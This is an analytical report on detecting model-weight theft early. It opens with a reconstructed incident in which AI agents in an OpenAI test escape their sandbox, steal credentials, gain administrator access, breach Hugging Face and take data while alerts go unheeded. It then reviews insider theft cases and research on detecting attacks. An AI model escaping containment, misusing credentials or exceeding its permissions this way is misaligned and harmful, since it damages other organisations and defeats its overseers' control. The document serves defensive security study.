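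They had repaired the service but had not changed the agents' behaviour. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. OpenAI doesn't mention an alert for these attempts, which resemble the refused requests at Larkspur. Just after midnight on 8 July another attempt succeeded, and by that afternoon the agents had a new message board.

OpenAI's next alert came six days after the agents had left Hugging Face. In the meantime, Hugging Face had announced the breach without knowing who was behind it, and on 17 July OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, which is how OpenAI learned that its own models were the attackers (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a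 timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its investigation, which somebody at OpenAI would presumably have recognised at once.

### How close the agents came to OpenAI's weights

For weight theft, the agents' activity inside OpenAI matters more than what they did at Hugging Face. OpenAI describes it separately because it didn't contribute to the breach. On 19 July it went as follows, in UTC:

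- **12:03.** The security tool raises its alert.
- **14:43.** The agents steal more credentials and use them to read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors.
- **15:59.** They gain full control of a machine outside their container.
- **16:48.** They create another administrator account on Artifactory.
- **17:34.** They solve the challenge that the test had set them.
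- **17:37.** Responders begin stopping the tests.

The first attempt to stop the tests came five hours and 34 minutes after the alert, and the agents made most of their progress in that time. If they had found a model the size of Kimi K3 at 14:43 and started sending it out at one gigabit per second, more than four-fifths of it would have been copied out by 17:37.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents could have reached any weights. The agents became administrators of a research cluster that supported the sandboxes, where a company probably wouldn't keep its models. But they also held access tokens for the services that manage OpenAI's cloud secrets and identities, which is the kind of access a weight thief would want. They tested what some of these credentials would let them do.

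The technical report mentions weights mainly when describing the response. By 23 July OpenAI had locked down the weights of the research model and related models. It moved them to restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began changing their encryption keys. It then found another saved version still in use, the sort of overlooked copy RAND had worried about, and shut it down on 29 July.

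OpenAI may have changed its encryption keys because it feared the agents had reached the old ones, but the change could equally have been a precaution with a model that had just hacked another company. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect customer data or its products. That statement doesn't mention weights, though OpenAI reports no weight theft. The agents gained administrator powers inside a frontier developer's research network, but it is unclear how much more access they would have needed to steal weights.

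### Seventeen thousand actions at Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and published a detailed timeline, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. In an online replay of the attack, Hugging Face counts 17,613 actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day:

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
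|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up a base |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking in and spreading |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network with stolen credentials |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Removing data and cleaning up |

At the time, Hugging Face could have seen only some of the reconnaissance on the quiet day before the busiest one, so it may be a less useful precursor than it looks. Much of Thursday's activity happened outside the company's network, because the agents ran the attack from a hijacked application on the servers of Modal, a cloud company. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from there while driving them out, and used them to reconstruct the attack.

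One act on Friday did involve Hugging Face directly. An agent found 14 of its users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that they worked and could make changes. This permission probing came 19 hours before secrets were first taken from the servers. Alone, it would have been a weak warning, because security researchers and thieves test leaked credentials all the time.

Once inside, the agents generated a lot of detectable activity, and Fortune (2026) reports that most of their actions failed. They were active from early Saturday until Monday afternoon, when Hugging Face cut their network access, about 58 hours after its servers first leaked secrets. They began taking private benchmark files on Sunday, at least 19 hours after that first leak. They began taking Hugging Face's source code early on Monday, 44 hours after the leak. An alarm on Saturday morning could well have prevented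 both thefts.

Several of Hugging Face's security tools picked up signals that weekend, but accounts differ on what happened next. According to noze's summary, nobody connected the signals during the attack, and the alerts stayed at too low a priority. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* describes a system that connected the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the connected signals revealed the breach, with the help of a language model that sorts the company's security alerts. All three could be right if the system connected the signals late, or connected them early but ranked them too low. In every version, the people who could have cut off the agents didn't get an urgent alarm when it would have helped most.

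The failed attempts probably made the intrusion easier to notice but harder to understand. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face describing the successful path as "hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones." Much of the evidence was also unreadable at first. An ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had disguised the rest.

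A noisy intruder can be easy to detect and still leave a security team unsure whether the intruder reached the weights. The team can cut off a stolen credential once it knows that someone is misusing it, but to rule out access to the weights, it has to know which of several thousand attempts worked.

Network traffic records were more helpful on that last point. Hugging Face used them to rule out bulk copying from one of its internal databases. They should be even more useful for checking whether frontier weights were copied, because those files are much larger. Kimi K3 is about two thousand times the size of the largest benchmark file the agents are known to have taken.

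### Who had the authority to stop it

OpenAI had enough information to act before the breach. An employee saw the unauthorised internet access, a tool detected the port sweep, and responders understood much of what it meant. But the information stayed with separate groups, and the only time someone asked whether to stop the test, they were told no.

Something similar could easily happen with weights. Larkspur's thief read the files through an identity that reads weights most nights. An analyst who traced the alert to that identity would have found an approved job on a company cluster and might have closed the case. Identifying the account doesn't show that its activity was harmless, but people may stop investigating when they recognize the account.

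OpenAI has since changed the default. The staff it calls about the most serious alerts may end an experiment, and its half-hour rule for pausing suspicious activity dates from after this incident. On 27 June a test kept running unless someone found a reason to stop it. Under the new rule, someone has to find a reason to let it continue, which will mean some needless interruptions. OpenAI is also working on:

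- tools that can halt every test of a given kind, wherever it is running;
- automatic shutdown if nobody answers an alert;
- decoys in its research systems;
- a list of behaviours that staff must report upward, such as unauthorised coordination between agents;
- clearer rules on who may pause work or isolate a system.

Hugging Face made a simpler change, so that a high-severity signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Weekend coverage matters because the agents did most of their work at Hugging Face over a weekend.

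If the new half-hour limits had applied from the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, staff would have paused the tests by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. This is only a rough illustration of what faster action could achieve, because OpenAI describes those limits for monitors that read its models' reasoning, and the July alert came from an ordinary security tool.

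OpenAI says its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in the reasoning they produced before acting. But OpenAI made the claim after a long study of this incident, during which it improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour. It also gives no false positive rate. The method doesn't help against human thieves, because they don't write their plans in the company's logs.

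### Hindsight and an unusual intruder

The 46-day interval could just as well be 59 or 82 days, depending on which event is counted as the first. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) reports that the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller traced probing of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents back to 13 May. The probing included the compromise of two user accounts, but neither he nor OpenAI found direct evidence connecting it to the July attack. OpenAI's records go back further, to 20 April, when an agent first wrote an unexpected file to Artifactory.

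Searching backwards from a known breach will probably turn up an earlier first sign. In April that sign was one stray file, and nobody could reasonably have stopped a research programme over it. The 14 days from the port sweep are a fairer estimate of the time OpenAI wasted, because by then responders had the alert and much of the explanation.

Even that figure doesn't show that port sweeps are a good warning. We would also need to know how many similar alerts OpenAI received that year and how many led to nothing. If hundreds had led to nothing, the on-call staff may have made a reasonable decision that turned out badly. OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

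Outside checks cover only part of the period. CrowdStrike, a security company working as a paid adviser, helped validate OpenAI's main findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a separate inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. Their three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. A later article in Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The warnings with the longest lead times all came before 7 July.

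The agents were also unlike typical intruders. According to Cross, there were at least 1,200 of them. They worked through nights and weekends, shared what they found, and kept trying after thousands of failures. Human thieves would probably be slower, giving defenders more time, but also quieter, which might leave defenders with nothing to notice. OpenAI saw little sign that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers, something a professional weight thief would certainly try to do.

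Fortune's July article quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the cloud, they asked for it to be simulated rather than carried out. The sender can also learn from a simulation whether a credential would have allowed the real command, so some of this caution may have worked as permission probing.

The agents had to break into Hugging Face from outside, but they started inside OpenAI's network, with credentials the company had given them and a legitimate reason to use Artifactory. Their activity at OpenAI was closer to an employee misusing access than to an outsider using stolen credentials. The warnings that people saw and explained away came from this activity.

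## Court records and case files on insiders

The agents at OpenAI still had to probe the network, because nobody had told them what it contained. An employee who already works with the weights can copy them without probing first. Any warning before the copying has to come from other signs, such as the employee's resignation or outside business, or a colleague's worry.

Most of the evidence on thefts by insiders comes from court records and from researchers who compile those records. Nearly all of it concerns code, chip designs and documents rather than model weights. In the two best-known leaks of weights by people with access, the developers had already given the models to outsiders.

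### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs AI models, a job that gave him access to confidential designs. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. Prosecutors say this helped him avoid immediate detection, presumably because PDFs of notes don't look like chip designs.

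The government counted 1,255 stolen documents, about 14,000 pages in total, in its case against a former Google engineer, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The documents described Google's AI chips, the machines that hold them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. The indictment doesn't list model weights among the stolen secrets.

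The last column of this table is partly inferred from the indictment's description of Google's monitoring.

| Date | Event | What Google could have seen then |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding makes the first upload | A file transfer in its logs |
| 13 June 2022 | He starts to receive emails about a job offer from a Beijing start-up | Probably nothing |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | He spends five months in China and meets investors | His location, if he reported it or logged in openly |
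| 2 May 2023 | He makes the last upload of the first series | Another transfer in its logs |
| 24 November 2023 | He presents his own start-up, Zhisuan, at an investor conference in Beijing | Nothing, unless someone mentioned it |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files, to a second account | The upload, which Google did detect |
| 4, 6 and 8 December 2023 | A colleague scans his badge at a Google office while he is in China | The badge record and camera footage |
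| 14 December 2023 | He books a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January | Nothing |
| 26 December 2023 | He resigns | The resignation |

The indictment describes nothing that would have warned Google before the engineer's first upload. The emails about the start-up job came three weeks later, though Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) says prosecutors believed the start-up was already trying to recruit him when he began uploading. The theft went undetected for about 19 months after the first upload.

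Google's monitoring detected the upload of 2 December, and an investigator asked Ding about it within a week. He said he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave, then signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google apparently accepted this without searching his earlier uploads. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, reports in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and therefore after he signed the statement.

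On about 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. This led it to cut off his access and search his network history, where it found a year of uploads that had been in its logs all along. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

The oddest missed sign was that a colleague scanned Ding's badge while he was away. Google has an alert for an employee who seems to be in two places at once, for example when someone badges into one office and logs in from another country. The indictment doesn't say whether that alert went off for Ding. The colleague knew he was away, but seems to have told Google only when investigators asked.

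A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The jury found 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets unproved, according to the defence motion summarised in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial in US trade secret case* (2026). In August the judge let the theft counts stand but threw out the espionage counts, because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a sentence of one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

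Weight theft is probably easier to detect than this case suggests in one respect, because weights are much larger than the files Ding took. Even at a megabyte per page, 14,000 pages would take up 14 gigabytes, less than a hundredth of the size of Kimi K3. Ding could paste the material into a notes program and spread the transfers over a year without anyone noticing, but neither method would work well with weights. The case also suggests that a company can have the right log entries for a year and a half and not look at them, and larger files wouldn't fix that.

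### A resignation at xAI

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) is one side's account, though it says that Li admitted the copying in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present.

Li was one of xAI's first 20 or so engineers and had access to all of its technology. In the summer of 2025 he sold about $7 million of his shares. On 25 July, the day the last of the money arrived, he allegedly renamed and compressed confidential files, copied them from his work laptop to personal storage, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned on 28 July, left on 1 August, and was due to start at OpenAI on 19 August. xAI discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent such transfers.

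xAI arranged the second part of the share sale because it valued Li and wanted to keep him, so the sale looks like a warning only in hindsight. His resignation was a better trigger for a check. If xAI had reviewed his recent transfers the day he resigned, it could have found the copying two weeks sooner, while he still worked there, though still three days after it happened. In three days, a thief could copy a model the size of Kimi K3 about 20 times at one gigabit per second.

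xAI counts model weights among its trade secrets, but its description of what Li took doesn't mention them. A second suit, against OpenAI itself, concerned source code. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025) reports xAI's claim that OpenAI had hired at least eight of its employees to get at its secrets and had encouraged Li and another engineer to steal code.

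A judge dismissed that suit in February 2026 and an amended version later in the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. She found that xAI had pointed to eight people leaving for the same rival at about the same time without showing misconduct by OpenAI, and that asking a candidate about past projects is routine in hiring. Moves to a rival would likewise be weak evidence of theft for a security team, because AI researchers change employers often and most of them presumably take nothing.

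### Two models that leaked from people with access

Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, said it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of an early customer.

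These leaks involved real weights, which makes them more relevant than either court case. They also came with the least warning, since the public accounts mention no precursor. The leakers didn't need to search for the files or break in anywhere. They presumably copied them on computers that Meta and Mistral didn't monitor, so neither company would have had logs of the copying. The largest LLaMA model has 65 billion weights, which take up about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A gigabit connection can send that in under 20 minutes.

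Mensch said the Mistral copy carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies where a copy came from. A watermark can help trace a leak afterwards and might deter someone who knows about it, but it gives no warning. The owners could have known beforehand only how many people had a copy, which was a reason to expect a leak eventually but didn't indicate who would leak it or when. The same applies to a frontier developer that keeps copies of its weights with partners whose logs it can't read.

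### Forty-eight prosecuted thieves

A larger set of cases can reveal more about timing. CERT, a research programme at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected cases of insider crime since 2002. In *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, Moore, Cappelli and colleagues (2011) studied 48 thefts of confidential information that were prosecuted in US courts.

The researchers divided the thieves into two types. In 27 cases, the thief acted mostly alone and took material to a new job or a side business. They call these people "entitled independents" because many seemed to feel that the work belonged to them. The other 21 were "ambitious leaders", who planned their thefts more and in some cases sought wider access first. An ambitious leader is therefore more likely to leave warning signs in a log, such as a request for new access, which someone can question.

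The entitled independents offered less to notice:

- Three quarters stole information from their own area of responsibility.
- 41 percent had signed an agreement about intellectual property, which evidently didn't stop them.
- A third had expressed dissatisfaction, often after the company refused a raise, a promotion or a transfer.
- 37 percent took the material just in case, with no particular plan for it.

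The last figure is discouraging for early warning, because people without a plan don't make preparations. It may apply less to weights. An insider can save an old project folder in a minute with little thought, but has to find somewhere to store a file of more than a terabyte.

Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013) found in *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* that, in 48 cases, more than half of the thieves took at least some of the material within 30 days of leaving. The researchers therefore propose that the personnel department tell the security team whenever someone with access to important secrets resigns, and that the team review that person's recent activity. They estimate that reviewing the last two months would catch about 70 percent of thieves.

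This figure is useful but limited, because it concerns only each thief's *last* known theft. Someone who stole for years counts as caught if the final theft falls within the window. For example, a review of the two months before Ding's last day, 5 January 2024, would have found his upload of 2 December but not the thousand files he had taken before May.

The estimate also assumes that most of the harm comes after the employee leaves, so a company can still act if it discovers the theft before then. That is reasonable for a salesman who takes a customer list to his next job, but not for model weights. An engineer who copies a model can pass it to someone else the next day, in which case her employer gains little by discovering the theft before she leaves.

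Finally, a reviewer has to be able to tell theft from honest work. The 2013 study leaves how to do this to future research, and states that no organisation was known to have tried its method.

Other figures also link theft to departures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trade secrets top list of IP stolen* summarises a report in which about 65 percent of insiders who stole intellectual property had already accepted a job with a competitor or started their own company before the theft. Ding and Li would both fit this pattern if their accusers are right about the timing. An accepted job offer could therefore precede a theft by days or weeks, but the current employer is usually the last to learn of it.

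### The critical path

Eric Shaw, a clinical psychologist who also worked on CERT's 2011 study, tried with Laura Sellers to describe what happens before any copying starts. Their "critical path", published in 2015 in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, has four stages that may lead to a hostile act:

1. The person has some predisposition, such as a history of breaking rules or serious trouble getting on with others.
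2. Stress is added, at work, at home or over money.
3. The person behaves in ways that worry people, for example by quarrelling, ignoring security rules or hiding foreign contacts.
4. The organisation responds badly. It may ignore the behaviour, investigate it poorly, or dismiss the person in a way that makes matters worse.

Suppose an engineer at Larkspur had two disputes with managers at earlier jobs. Larkspur passes him over for promotion in March, while he is going through a divorce. In April he starts copying work files to his own laptop against the rules, and a colleague tells their manager, who is busy and does nothing. In June he steals the weights. On this model, someone had three months to help him, move him to other work or limit his access, which is far longer than the warning any log would give.

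Almost everyone has stressful months, though, and most people who are passed over for promotion don't steal anything. The path makes more sense as advice on how to respond to a troubled employee than as a way to find thieves. The fourth stage, the organisation's response, is the most useful part because the organisation controls it.

The model also doesn't fit every thief. Ding seems to have been driven more by starting a company than by strain. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes the judge as finding "overwhelming evidence" that he meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. Two thirds of CERT's entitled independents had no recorded dissatisfaction either, though some may have been dissatisfied without saying so.

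### Thieves without a comparison group

These files cover only insiders who were caught. CERT's cases also had to reach court with enough detail to study, which excludes anyone whose employer fired them quietly. Moore and colleagues warn that their findings can't be generalised with any confidence to other cases of the same kind.

Part of the 30-day pattern may come from how companies look for theft. An employer has much more reason to check the logs of someone who has just left for a rival than those of someone who stole three years ago and stayed. Thefts close to a departure are therefore more likely to enter the files, though nobody knows how much more likely.

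A bigger gap is that the files contain no honest employees. They can show how many thieves copied files shortly before leaving, but not how many other leavers did the same. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who leave AI companies, ten are thieves, and seven of those ten copied files to a personal account in their last two months. If 5 percent of the honest leavers also did so, perhaps to keep payslips or family photos, a review for such copying would flag 57 people, about one in eight of them a thief. If half of the honest leavers did so, it would flag 502 people, about one in 72 of them a thief. CERT's figure of 70 percent is compatible with both rates of copying among honest leavers.

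Researchers quoted by SecurityWeek say "we do not yet have controlled research" on the visible differences between employees who only intend to steal and those who act. The slides in Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) show that between 34 and 55 percent of organisations reported an insider incident in surveys from 2004 to 2018, with no clear trend. Those figures count organisations and cover incidents of every kind, so they don't give the share of employees who steal. Tests of automated detectors measure false alarms, but mostly on simulated staff.

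A comparison group matters less once someone has started to send out weights, because so large a transfer is suspicious whoever makes it.

### Objections to watching staff

To catch earlier signs, a company has to watch its staff more closely. According to the indictment, Google collects badge times, login addresses and sign-in records in one database, which software and analysts search for risks. Such a database can show roughly where each employee is on most working days. Applying the critical path would mean also looking into people's marriages, debts and health. Once a company suspects someone, the search can become very broad. xAI says Li signed a document that let investigators copy all the data on his devices, including personal data.

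Moore and colleagues list privacy among the constraints on their proposal, along with cost and the legality of the review. They want employees to consent in advance, and limit the extra scrutiny to people who are leaving and had access to important secrets. That seems a fair compromise for an ordinary company, but it would miss a weight thief who doesn't plan to leave.

Surveillance may also damage the trust that early warnings depend on. By RAND's figure, 40 percent of convicted employees had colleagues who noticed something. Colleagues might report less if they expected each report to start an investigation of a friend. A clumsy investigation could itself be the bad response in Shaw and Sellers's fourth stage.

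Employees can also break a company's rules without committing a crime. Ding's lawyer told the jury that "you can be a bad employee" without being a criminal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jury convicted him, but its doubts about most of the alleged secrets suggest that she had a point about how much companies call secret. An alarm that goes off at every policy breach will catch many people who are merely careless.

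A developer can avoid some of these problems by monitoring the weights instead of the people. A rule that two people must approve any copy of a frontier model applies to everyone and doesn't require judging anyone's character or private life. It is practical because few employees ever need to take the weights out of the company's systems. The same rule would be impractical for documents, which engineers copy routinely.

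Some suspicion by nationality is deliberate, which makes it harder to dismiss as a side effect. The Department of Justice's 2024 announcement of Ding's arrest, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, identifies him by nationality in the headline, and xAI's complaint mentions which country issued Li's passport. Ding's lawyers argued that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, but the judge rejected the claim, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

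Foreign governments do recruit and threaten employees, and they can more easily threaten someone whose family lives under their rule. This risk is real, and developers fear the most capable states more than any other attackers. But neither court case supports using nationality to decide who gets extra scrutiny. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. Li was moving to an American company. In the report that Infosecurity Magazine summarised, only a quarter of thieves gave what they took to a foreign company or country.

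Nationality would be a poor test even if the suspicion had some basis. Suppose for the sake of argument that a developer has 500 Chinese employees and 4,500 others, and that one in 1,000 of the Chinese employees and one in 10,000 of the others would steal weights. Watching only the Chinese employees would put about 500 honest people under suspicion and still miss nearly half of the expected thefts, because the other group is so much larger.

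Google's travel rule is somewhat fairer because it depends on an employee's location, not their citizenship. The company automatically limits network access for any employee who travels to certain countries, including China, North Korea and Iran. Staff with relatives in those countries will still be affected far more often than their colleagues.

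## Tests of whether early signals predict attacks or find thieves

Case files on thieves can't show how often a warning sign is a false alarm. Some researchers have measured this, or come close, by recording signals first and then checking what followed. They studied scans of ordinary computers, and tried to find thieves, mostly fictional ones, in company logs. None of them studied weight theft, but their results still matter for it, because a sign that predicts common attacks poorly will probably predict a very rare one even worse.

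### Scans before attacks

A port scan tries a computer's numbered connection points, called ports, to find out which services it offers. A vulnerability scan then checks those services for known flaws. Security staff often treated port scans as a sign that an attack would follow, but few people had tested this before *An experimental evaluation to determine if port scans are precursors* (Panjwani, Tan and colleagues, 2005). The researchers put two target computers on a busy part of a network, collected 48 days of traffic, and sorted the traffic between each pair of addresses into scans and attacks.

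Internet News' *Do Hackers Look Before They Leap?* (2005) reports that more than half of the attacks had no scan before them, and only about 5 percent followed a port scan alone. The best predictor was a port scan combined with a vulnerability scan. *Security expert finds port scans not tied to hack attacks* reports that this combination came before nearly three-quarters of the attacks that followed any scan, which is about a third of all attacks.

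These percentages measure how many attacks were preceded by scans, but a security team that sees a scan wants to know whether an attack will follow. Michel Cukier, one of the researchers, said that few port scans lead to an attack, according to Network Computing's *Security Expert Finds Port Scans Not Tied To Hack Attacks* (2005). He also cautioned that the setup of the test computers may have affected the results.

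The test could also have missed some scans, because it connected a scan to an attack only if both came from the same address. *How Dangerous Is Internet Scanning?* (Raftopoulos, Glatz and colleagues, 2015) describes a case where matching by address would have been badly misleading. In February 2011 a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, searched the internet for servers that handle online phone calls. It probed about 77,000 computers at a Swiss university, and 1,748 of them replied.

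Attack alerts for the computers that replied to the scan rose from 0.4 per computer per day before it to 3.7 afterwards. The rate for the university's other computers stayed around 1.2. At least 142 of the computers that replied were eventually compromised. Only 17 of the 6,676 addresses used in the attacks had also been used in the scan, so a test that matched addresses would have recorded nearly all the attacks as having no scan before them.

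The study is good evidence that a scan can predict attacks, because it had a comparison group. The computers that replied differed from the others because they were running something that answered. But they had received fewer alerts than the others before the scan, so that difference alone doesn't explain the later rise in alerts. The reply was the useful signal, because about 98 percent of the probed computers never answered. For an AI company, this suggests paying more attention to any server that answers a stranger's request when it shouldn't than to the requests themselves.

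However, the university would have had little time to act. Its intrusion detector flagged only 4 percent of the probes, and the attacks were already increasing during the scan.

### Surges before new flaws

A jump in hostile traffic against one company's products might mean that someone has found a new flaw in them. GreyNoise tested this idea in 2025 with 216 spikes in traffic that its sensors had recorded since September 2024. After 80 percent of the spikes, a new flaw in the same technology became public within six weeks, and after 50 percent, within three weeks. GreyNoise (2025) reported in its announcement that most of the traffic consisted of attempts to exploit old flaws. It said attackers may use old exploits to find out who owns a product or to look for new flaws in it.

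The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret without a control, such as the share of randomly chosen dates that were followed by a newly announced flaw within six weeks. Some vendors announce flaws often. A vendor that announced 14 a year at random times would have an 80 percent chance of announcing at least one in any six-week period.

GreyNoise's choice of data may also have made the result look stronger than it was. In CyberWire's *The CVE countdown clock* (2025), Bob Rudis of GreyNoise said the team left out products under constant attack because it could find no pattern in them. The pattern appeared in products from only eight vendors. The roughly 200 spikes were followed by fewer than 30 different flaws, so many of the successes counted the same flaw more than once. Rudis presented the result as a correlation and didn't claim causation.

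GreyNoise's next study did compare its results with chance. It covered 104 surges against 18 vendors' products between December 2025 and March 2026. About half came in the three weeks before a new flaw was disclosed, 36 percent more than chance would produce, according to SC Media's *GreyNoise finds attacker activity surges before vulnerability disclosures*. If this means 1.36 times the chance rate, about 37 surges in 100 would have been followed by a disclosure within three weeks by chance alone. Over six weeks, the share followed by a disclosure was nearly two-thirds, Cybersecurity Dive reported, compared with 80 percent in the first study.

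GreyNoise's signal has no match a third of the time, and the company's own report calls the findings hypotheses to investigate. The founder's claim in CyberScoop's *Network ‘background noise’ may predict the next big edge-device vulnerability* that the pattern is "like clockwork now" therefore seems too strong. The median lead time of 11 days in GreyNoise's *The internet changes before the advisory drops* would still be useful, though the signal gave only one day's notice of one serious flaw in Fortinet's products. A rise in the number of sessions was a better sign than a rise in the number of addresses, which CyberScoop says shouldn't on its own lead anyone to expect a new flaw.

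A frontier developer can't infer from such a surge that someone wants its weights. The surge might be a reason to restrict access to its firewalls for a few weeks, which would hinder a weight thief along with everyone else. It might even reveal an attacker with a zero-day. But Rudis said the most capable groups have largely stopped scanning the internet themselves and mostly look up their targets in commercial indexes.

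### One real alarm in seven hundred

A detector can be right about most people and still be wrong in nearly every alarm. Bayes' rule shows why:

P(theft given an alarm) = P(alarm given a theft) × P(theft) ÷ P(alarm)

P stands for probability. The first term on the right is the detector's hit rate, and the second is the base rate. P(alarm) is the probability of any alarm, real or false.

Suppose a company with 5,000 staff runs a detector on everyone's activity for 250 working days, which makes 1.25 million person-days. One employee spends 20 days stealing. The detector flags 90 percent of those days and 1 percent of all other person-days. This produces 18 true alarms and about 12,500 false ones, so about one alarm in 700 is real.

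The chance that a given person-day involves theft is one in 62,500 overall, and about 90 times higher when the alarm goes off.

Even so, the company would get 50 false alarms every working day. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100 security alerts a day, so this detector would increase the total by about half. If analysts spent 15 minutes on each false alarm, the example time limit in *After the Breach* (2024), they would spend twelve and a half hours a day on them. Analysts who have closed hundreds of false alarms will probably close the real one too, as may have happened with OpenAI's port sweep in June 2026.

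Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a system that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from attacks. A detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000 would still produce about ten false alarms a day, a third of all its alarms. He concluded that the false positive rate is the limiting factor for such a detector. Likewise, in the example of 5,000 staff, raising the hit rate from 90 to 100 percent adds two true alarms a year, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01 percent removes more than 12,000 false ones.

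### Real logs with planted thieves

To measure how well a detector works in practice, researchers need logs from real employees, some of them known thieves, and companies rarely share such data. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for one of the most realistic tests. In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (2013), Senator, Goldberg and colleagues used two months of records from about 5,500 people at a company they couldn't name. Software on those people's computers recorded logins, file use, emails, printing and web browsing, about 5.5 million actions a day.

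A separate team led by CERT, which also compiled the case files on insiders, wrote theft scenarios based on real cases and added matching actions to some employees' records. In September 2012, the added actions covered 13 people and 98 user-days (a user-day is one person's activity on one day). The detectors' designers learned which actions had been added only after they had produced their results.

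The best detector had an AUC of 0.979. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen planted user-day ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. At an AUC of 0.97, an average of 3 percent of ordinary user-days would rank above a planted one. The company had about 150,000 user-days a month, so that would be about 4,500 ordinary user-days.

Two detectors from the September test show how little AUC says about an analyst's workload:

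| Detector | AUC | Planted user-days in its top 50 | In its top 500 | In its top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General search for unusual behaviour | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Search for a leader who recruits colleagues to steal | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

An analyst who can check 500 user-days a month would do far better with the second detector, despite its lower AUC. But it was designed for one kind of theft and ignored a third of the planted user-days because they didn't fit. Its designers also knew CERT's published cases, which the planting team had based its stories on, so the detector might not fit a real thief as well.

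The planted thefts were also much too common, at about 0.08 percent of user-days, or 50 times the rate in the example of 5,000 staff. One in 69 of the general detector's top 5,000 was a planted theft. If thefts were 50 times rarer, that share would fall to about one in 3,400.

Goldberg, Young and colleagues, in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (2017), extended the test to 16 months and 54 planted cases. The best detector changed from month to month, and nobody could have known in advance which one to trust. In one planted scenario, two groups of three employees conspired to steal files and start a company. The first user-days that would have exposed the two groups ranked 13th and 17th out of about 150,000, so an analyst could have reached them in a day or two. But those rankings came from the best detector for that month, which was chosen using the known answers. The researchers also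 couldn't measure the actual false positive rate, because they didn't know whether any of the real employees were thieves.

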